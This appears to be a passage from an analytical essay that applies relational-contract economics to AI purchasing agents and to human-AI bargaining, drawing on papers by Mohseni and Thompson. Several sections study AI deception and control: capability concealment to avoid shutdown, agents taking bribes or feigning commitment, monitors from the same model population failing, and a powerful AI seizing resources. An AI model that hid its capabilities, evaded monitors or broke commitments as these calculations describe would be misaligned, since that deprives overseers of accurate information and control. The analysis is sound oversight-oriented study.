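The selection effect should apply to a manufacturer that uses five purchasing agents with different underlying models and experience. If they would gain 1, 3, 6, 10 and 25 by leaving, an exit cost of 8 would keep the three that would gain 1, 3 and 6, as before.

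If the five agents are copies of one model with similar notes, they may all have about the same prospects. If each would gain 9 by leaving, all five would leave at an exit cost of 8 and stay at a cost of 10. If the cost were too low, the manufacturer would not be warned by a gradual loss of its best agents.

A hosted agent's departure would also do less damage, because most of its skill would stay behind for a fresh copy to use. The eight who left Shockley's laboratory took their skills with them.

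The host can also reset an agent to a saved state from before it received a competitor's offer, which no employer can do to a person. The reset would erase whatever the agent had learned since that state was saved, and the competitor could repeat the offer.

Unlike a Silicon Valley engineer, an agent would also struggle to leave with a half-formed idea. The manufacturer can read the agent's working notes, and if the agent lost them, it would have to rediscover the idea elsewhere.

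The clearest difference from Shockley's eight is that an agent has no legal standing to found a company. An investor who wants its skills would deal with the model's developer or with people who know how to use the agent. The manufacturer's own purchasing staff are the most likely founders of a spinout. They know which suppliers matter and how they set up the agent. They can also rent the same model for a new firm, so confining the agent would do nothing to stop them.

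## How growing capability changes the cost of leaving

Parties usually set the terms of an agreement once, but conditions keep changing. In a 1996 article, Klein called the conditions under which neither side gains by breaking an agreement the "self-enforcing range". An unexpected change in prices or technology can push even sincere parties outside that range.

Suppose the manufacturer pays its purchasing agent 10.4 units a month, the agent could get 2.67 a month elsewhere, and the other numbers are as before. The agent then refuses any bribe up to 33.6, and the manufacturer keeps the agent's notes private as long as the agent's work is worth at least 15.51 a month. If the pay were raised to 10.8, the agent would refuse bribes up to 37.2, but the manufacturer would sell the notes if the work were worth less than 15.91 a month. Changing the pay only shifts the range of bribes and work values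 over which both sides keep to the arrangement, while a larger relational surplus widens that range.

In the oil industry, conditions have often changed enough to make breaking an agreement worthwhile. An oil company that has drilled in a foreign country can't take the wells home, so the government can seize them or impose a surprise tax. Bolivia, Russia and Venezuela were among the countries that did so while oil prices rose sharply between 2003 and 2008. Stroebel and van Benthem (2013), in *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, found that expropriation was more likely when the oil price was high, where the country had less to lose from breaking a contract, and where it had more expertise in producing oil itself. A high price raises the one-time gain from a breach, and local expertise makes the country better able to manage without the company. Greater capability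 could likewise raise an AI agent's one-time gain from breaking an agreement and make the agent better able to manage on its own.

Oil companies seem to have allowed for a country's ability to run its wells without them. A company that shields a government from low oil prices expects to keep more of the profit when prices are high, which is when the government is most tempted to seize the wells. Stroebel and van Benthem studied 2,468 contracts from 38 countries and found that countries with more expertise of their own got less protection from low prices.

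### When an agent outgrows its job

Suppose better models multiply the agent's outside option and the bribes it attracts by a factor *k*. Its work for the manufacturer is still worth 16 a month, because the factory needs no more parts than before. The joint condition becomes

9 · (16 − 4 − 2.67*k* − 4) ≥ 30*k* + 10

At *k* = 1, this condition is the earlier comparison of 48 with 40. It fails once *k* exceeds about 1.15, and then no rate of pay can keep both sides honest.

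If the agent's work for the manufacturer grows in value at the same rate, the 16 becomes 16*k* and the margin widens instead. The table compares the two cases. Its numbers extend the invented example, and no study has measured the real values.

| *k* | Both temptations | Future surplus if the work stays worth 16 | Future surplus if the work grows too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 48 | 48 |
| 1.2 | 46 | 43.2 | 72 |
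| 1.5 | 55 | 36 | 108 |
| 2 | 70 | 24 | 168 |

The agent still has to receive some of the gain. If the work had doubled in value at *k* = 2, any pay between 16 and 26.89 would keep both sides honest. At the old pay of 10, the agent would lose only 6 by taking a bribe of 60.

If the outside option and the bribe both double, the work needs to become only about 32% more valuable. If everything in the condition doubled, including the cost of the agent's computing time, the manufacturer's fallback and the price of the notes, the comparison would be between 96 and 80. The factor *k* would cancel, and cooperation would be as secure as before.

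Greater capability therefore endangers the agreement only if the agent's opportunities elsewhere, including bribes, grow much faster than its value to the manufacturer. The agent can also leave the range without becoming more capable. For example, if a new service that let agents carry their notes between principals raised the outside option from 2.67 to more than 3.56, no rate of pay would work. The agent's capability matters less than its dependence on the manufacturer, meaning how much it would lose by having to replace what the manufacturer provides.

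Greater capability can still reduce an agent's dependence, because a more capable agent may learn faster. In the earlier example, the agent would stay if it needed four months to relearn the suppliers for a competitor, and leave if it needed three. A manufacturer with several agents would probably lose its fastest learners first, much as the risk of a lawsuit failed to keep the inventors with the best prospects from leaving.

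A principal can also reduce an agent's dependence by training it. *Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017) studies a firm that trains a novice in skills that are useful anywhere. Fast training makes the novice productive sooner, but, as a working-paper version points out, it leaves less knowledge to pass on and so gives the novice less reason to stay. The firm profits most from a slow apprenticeship, which lasts longer than is efficient. The novice first gets enough free training to produce 1/e, or about 37%, of the efficient output, and then earns the rest of the knowledge by working.

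The manufacturer could likewise release its supplier records to the agent in stages. This would keep the agent from leaving only while some records were still unreleased and it couldn't work out their contents from the orders it placed. By contrast, upgrading the agent to a new model improves its general skills in a day.

### Humans and AI as two parties

Mohseni (2026) asks in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* whether people can rely on AI continuing to need them. The paper concerns AI far more capable than people, so it doesn't describe today's purchasing agents, but its model separates capability from dependence.

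In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI turns each unit it keeps into κ units of whatever it pursues, so κ measures its capability. It can produce at that rate only if humans get a large enough share to maintain the labour, institutions and infrastructure it relies on. Otherwise its output falls to a fraction θ of the full rate. θ measures the AI's independence, ranging from 0 if it can produce nothing without human support to 1 if it doesn't need that support.

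An AI that cares nothing for people can keep all the resources and do without human help, producing κθ, or give humans a share *x* that keeps them working, producing κ(1 − *x*). It prefers to share only if *x* is less than 1 − θ. Capability, κ, multiplies both amounts, so it does not affect the choice.

Suppose humans need a third of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. At θ = 0.5, the AI would give up as much as half, so a deal can benefit both sides. At θ = 0.7, it would give up no more than 0.3, and no such deal exists, whether κ is 1 or 1,000. In general, the two sides can both do better together than apart only if

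θ < 1 − max(*n*, *h*)

where *n* is the share that keeps humans contributing and *h* is the share that makes them as well off as they were before AI.

Meeting this condition makes a good deal possible but doesn't guarantee it. Bargaining leaves people at least as well off as they would be if talks failed, but that could mean having lost a conflict, or having lost land and energy to an AI that could outbid them. An AI with overwhelming bargaining power would pay people only enough to keep them working and stop them from walking away. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameters. A mutually beneficial deal was possible in 62% of them, but people stayed above their earlier standard of living without relying on the AI's goodwill in only 37%. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges chosen, so they aren't probabilities.

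People also get leverage from the damage they could do to the AI if bargaining failed. Mohseni's γ measures this damage as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources and full human support. An AI that doesn't care about people will keep them above their earlier standard only if 1 − θ + γ is greater than the share of resources they need. At θ = 0.8, people who need a third of the resources would have to be able to do damage equal to more than 13% of that output.

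A threat of fixed size deters an AI less as the AI becomes more capable. If people can destroy 50 units of output, γ is 0.5 for an AI that could produce 100 and only 0.05 for one that could produce 1,000. A stake of fixed size that an agent would forfeit by leaving also deters it less as its opportunities grow. An AI that cooperates only because of such threats would be better off if people didn't exist, so Mohseni doesn't count the relationship as mutually beneficial.

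If the AI neither needs people nor has anything to fear from them, people stay above their earlier standard only if the AI cares about them. The model weights this concern between 0 and 1. The weight required to keep people above that standard approaches 1 as capability grows if the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that the value it gets from extra resources keeps growing relative to what people get from them. If its goals can be satisfied, a more moderate weight is enough.

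### Suppliers that others can undercut

An AI may depend heavily on an input without giving its suppliers any leverage. Suppose an AI needs electricity that is worth 100 to it, and two identical power companies can each supply the full amount. A company that makes no sale still gets 5. If one asks for 50, the other can offer 49, and they undercut each other until the winner gets only 5. Mohseni proves that identical competing suppliers end up with no more than they would get without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input. The suppliers could avoid this by jointly controlling the supply.

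The manufacturer gets little leverage from the computing time it gives the purchasing agent, since dozens of providers rent out the same thing. The manufacturer's records of its suppliers' late deliveries give it more leverage, but only until another customer of those suppliers offers the agent equally good records.

Competition among AIs for human partners can raise people's share only as far as 1 − θ, because beyond that an AI does better without a human partner.

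Governments could try to keep their leverage over AI by controlling scarce inputs such as advanced chips, but that leverage belongs to whoever controls the chips. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, the 5% of the population that controls what the AI needs stays above its earlier standard without the AI's goodwill until θ reaches 0.92. Everyone else already depends on the AI's concern for them at θ = 0.5, and the AI has to give them a weight of at least 0.81. The gap comes from assuming that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict.

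### What the argument takes for granted

The algebra behind the condition on θ is simple and hard to dispute, but it is much less certain that real AI systems will cross the threshold. Mohseni assumes without proof that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. The model also rests on the assumptions that AI's bargaining power will grow and that conflict will become less costly for AI and more costly for people. AI could remain dependent on people indefinitely if technology keeps creating new tasks that only people can do.

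Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted, such as the one between cells and the mitochondria that supply their energy. Mohseni replies that they last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. When tractors and motor vehicles replaced horses and mules in the United States, most of the animals' population disappeared.

Economic growth might help by reducing the share of output needed to support people, but an AI that gained nothing from them would still have no reason to provide even that. Institutions might also hold the AI to its agreements, but legal rights for AIs protect people only while AIs benefit from trading with them. Once people lost that leverage, the laws would need to be enforced by another AI or by a constraint built into the AI itself.

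The objection that most limits the argument is that an independent AI could leave people alone. Mohseni agrees that people would then be no worse off than before AI. They would be in danger if the AI wanted the land, energy and materials they live on, which again depends on whether its goals are insatiable.

### Why a powerful AI might hold back

Thompson (2026) is more optimistic in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, which describes an AI that is far stronger than people, doesn't care about them and wants what they produce, such as zinc. If people can credibly punish theft, the AI trades with them. If they can't, but can move to a rival AI's territory, the local AI limits what it takes so that they will stay.

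Even an AI with no rivals may limit what it takes from people if it is patient. Suppose it could either seize 100 units of zinc this year and then only 20 a year, because people had lost their reason to produce more, or tax them 60 a year indefinitely. Taxation is worth more to the AI at any annual discount factor above 0.5. A dictator with a secure hold on a country has a similar interest in its prosperity.

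An AI with only one chance to take the zinc might still pay for it. People could produce just enough to live on until the AI paid them in advance, since it can't steal zinc they haven't produced yet. Thompson adapts this idea from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The worst outcome therefore requires that people can neither punish the AI nor escape from it, and that the AI cares little about the future.

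The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Thompson asks whether an AI would take everything, while Mohseni asks whether people would be better off than before AI. In Thompson's model, people who pay the tax still lose, though less than people who are robbed.

Rivals, patience and payment in advance also restrain an AI only if it wants something people produce. Thompson argues that it might, even if it were better than people at everything, because its time could be more valuable on other tasks. People would then have some value to the AI, but Mohseni's condition holds only if that value exceeds the cost of the share they need. Thompson discusses a self-sufficient AI only briefly, suggesting that it would have little reason to steal. Thompson also suggests that people might pay it to limit side effects such as pollution, but it isn't clear what they could pay it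 with.

Thompson also warns that training AI to ignore the distant future, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could make a powerful system more predatory. Short-sightedness would also weaken a purchasing agent's reasons to be honest.

In the purchasing case, the manufacturer is currently the stronger side, so if it confines the agent, little besides its own patience restrains it.

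### Outside options that the principal can't see

The manufacturer can adjust its terms only if it knows that the agent's alternatives have improved. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (Halac, 2012) analyses repeated dealings in which one side doesn't know the other's outside option. Most of the article is about a principal whose outside option is private, but Halac finds that the main results also hold when the agent's is private instead.

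How the agent would want to mislead the manufacturer depends on who sets the terms. If the manufacturer sets the pay, an agent with poor alternatives gains by pretending to have good ones. An agent with good alternatives gains by pretending to be committed if it makes the offers itself, because it can promise to compensate the manufacturer for bad results in return for higher fixed pay, then leave when the compensation falls due.

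In Halac's model, the contract a party offers or accepts never fully reveals that party's outside option. The other side learns it for certain only from a rejected offer or a broken promise. A manufacturer might therefore learn that the relationship was no longer self-enforcing only after the agent had taken a bribe.

The manufacturer could try to learn the agent's alternative earlier by making a low offer. Suppose it knows that the agent could get either 2.67 or 4 a month elsewhere, but not which, and that it could take the whole surplus once it found out. An offer that only the agent with the worse alternative would accept can't leave that agent with more than 4 this month, so accepting would gain it at most 1.33. But accepting would also reveal its weak position, and the manufacturer would then pay it 1.33 less in every later month, a loss worth 12 today. Both kinds of agent would therefore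 refuse. Halac shows that such an offer can separate the two kinds only if the discount factor is 0.5 or lower.

A cautious manufacturer can pay enough to keep the agent honest even in the worse case. If it doesn't know whether *k* is 1 or 1.1, and the value of the work hasn't changed, pay of 10.6 keeps the agent honest in both cases. This costs 0.6 a month more than the minimum for an agent that hasn't improved. If *k* might be 1.2, no level of pay works for both cases.

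Accepting that some agreements will fail can even be sensible. Oil companies can't observe exactly what a breach would cost a government, and Stroebel and van Benthem show that the best available contract may then lead to some expropriations. Preventing all of them would sacrifice too much of the protection against low prices that makes the contract worth having.

Testing an agent may not reveal its capability either. Mohseni considers a case in which people would shut down an AI if they recognised that it was highly capable. Suppose continuing to run is worth 100 to the AI, and evaluators detect 60% of attempts to hide its ability. The AI will then hide its ability if doing so reduces its payoff by less than 40. This is true whether or not the AI shares human values, so concealment doesn't prove bad intentions. The result holds only if highly capable systems are rare enough that people keep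 running the ones that appear weak.

Mohseni concludes that a decision to halt an AI shouldn't depend on its capability alone. Similarly, a manufacturer that announced it would replace any agent that received a good outside offer would give its agent a reason to hide such offers.

### Signs that dependence is falling

Mohseni recommends tracking how much AI systems still depend on people for what they need, such as labour, chips and power. The manufacturer could do something similar for its purchasing agent, using evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

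| What to track | How the manufacturer could check it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost | Price the agent's computing time and tools on the open market | Substitutes become cheaper |
| Relearning time | Start a fresh copy without notes and see how soon it matches the agent | The copy catches up sooner |
| Alternative suppliers | Count the independent firms that offer each resource | A second firm offers something that only the manufacturer had |
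| Exclusive inputs | Estimate how much of the agent's output relies on things nobody else provides | The share falls |
| Temptation | Add up the orders the agent can place without review | The total grows faster than the agent's future pay |

A copy that recognised the relearning test might distort the result by learning slowly on purpose. Prices and the number of suppliers are harder for an agent to manipulate.

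The manufacturer also needs someone who can judge the results. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models people who choose between keeping their own skills and relying on AI. Keeping the skills is a disadvantage in normal times but protects people when AI fails, and it also determines how well they can control the spread of AI systems. If failures are rare, too few people may keep the skills for that control to work. A manufacturer whose agent has performed well for years will likewise be tempted to let its last experienced buyer go. Keeping the buyer makes padded orders easier to spot. But like any better fallback, it also gives the manufacturer less to lose by breaking its own promises.

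Using other AI systems as monitors carries a different risk. Suppose well-behaved systems leave 30% of their resources to people, while badly behaved ones keep everything. If monitors catch half of the badly behaved systems and take half of what those systems have, badly behaved systems lose only 25% on average, less than the well-behaved ones give up. In Mohseni's model, systems multiply in proportion to what they keep, so the badly behaved ones spread. If the monitors come from the same population, they also catch fewer offenders as bad behaviour becomes more common. A manufacturer that audits its agent with copies of the same model could face this problem.

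### How fast a stake would have to grow

If the agent's opportunities grow and its work remains worth 16 a month, a stake held by a third party can make up the difference for a while. With pay at 10.89, the joint condition requires a stake of at least 54*k* − 62. No stake is needed until *k* reaches 1.15, but at *k* = 2 the stake must be at least 46.

Suppose the agent's outside option and the bribes it attracts grow by 5% a month. The existing arrangement fails in the third month. *k* reaches 2 after just over fourteen months, and from then on the stake has to grow by more than 5 units a month, about half of the agent's pay. A balance fixed at the start would soon be too small.

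Beyond a *k* of about 2.58, no stake is large enough, because the agent would do better by leaving honestly and collecting its balance than by staying at the highest pay the manufacturer can credibly promise. If the manufacturer also deposited 10 to guarantee that it wouldn't sell the notes, it could credibly promise more, and the relationship could last until *k* reached 3. The two sides would then gain nothing by staying together, and beyond that point the agent would lose more by staying than the manufacturer would gain.

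These calculations assume that the agent's opportunities stay at each month's level permanently. An agent that expects its opportunities to keep growing has less to lose by cheating now, so the stake would have to be larger. If both sides could predict the exact month in which no terms would work, that month would have the same effect as a known end date, and cooperation could break down long before then.

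Mohseni describes a related problem. People who can still stop AI from becoming more independent may do so if they expect it to offer them worse terms afterwards, even when some later division of the gains would leave both sides better off. The AI could prevent this by committing now to how it will share those gains. People can get better terms while they can still stop it, but the commitment also has to bind a system that may later be able to outwit whoever enforces it. The purchasing agent and the manufacturer could agree at the outset that an escrow company will hold a rising share of the agent's pay, but the company's security would then have to improve as fast as the agent did.
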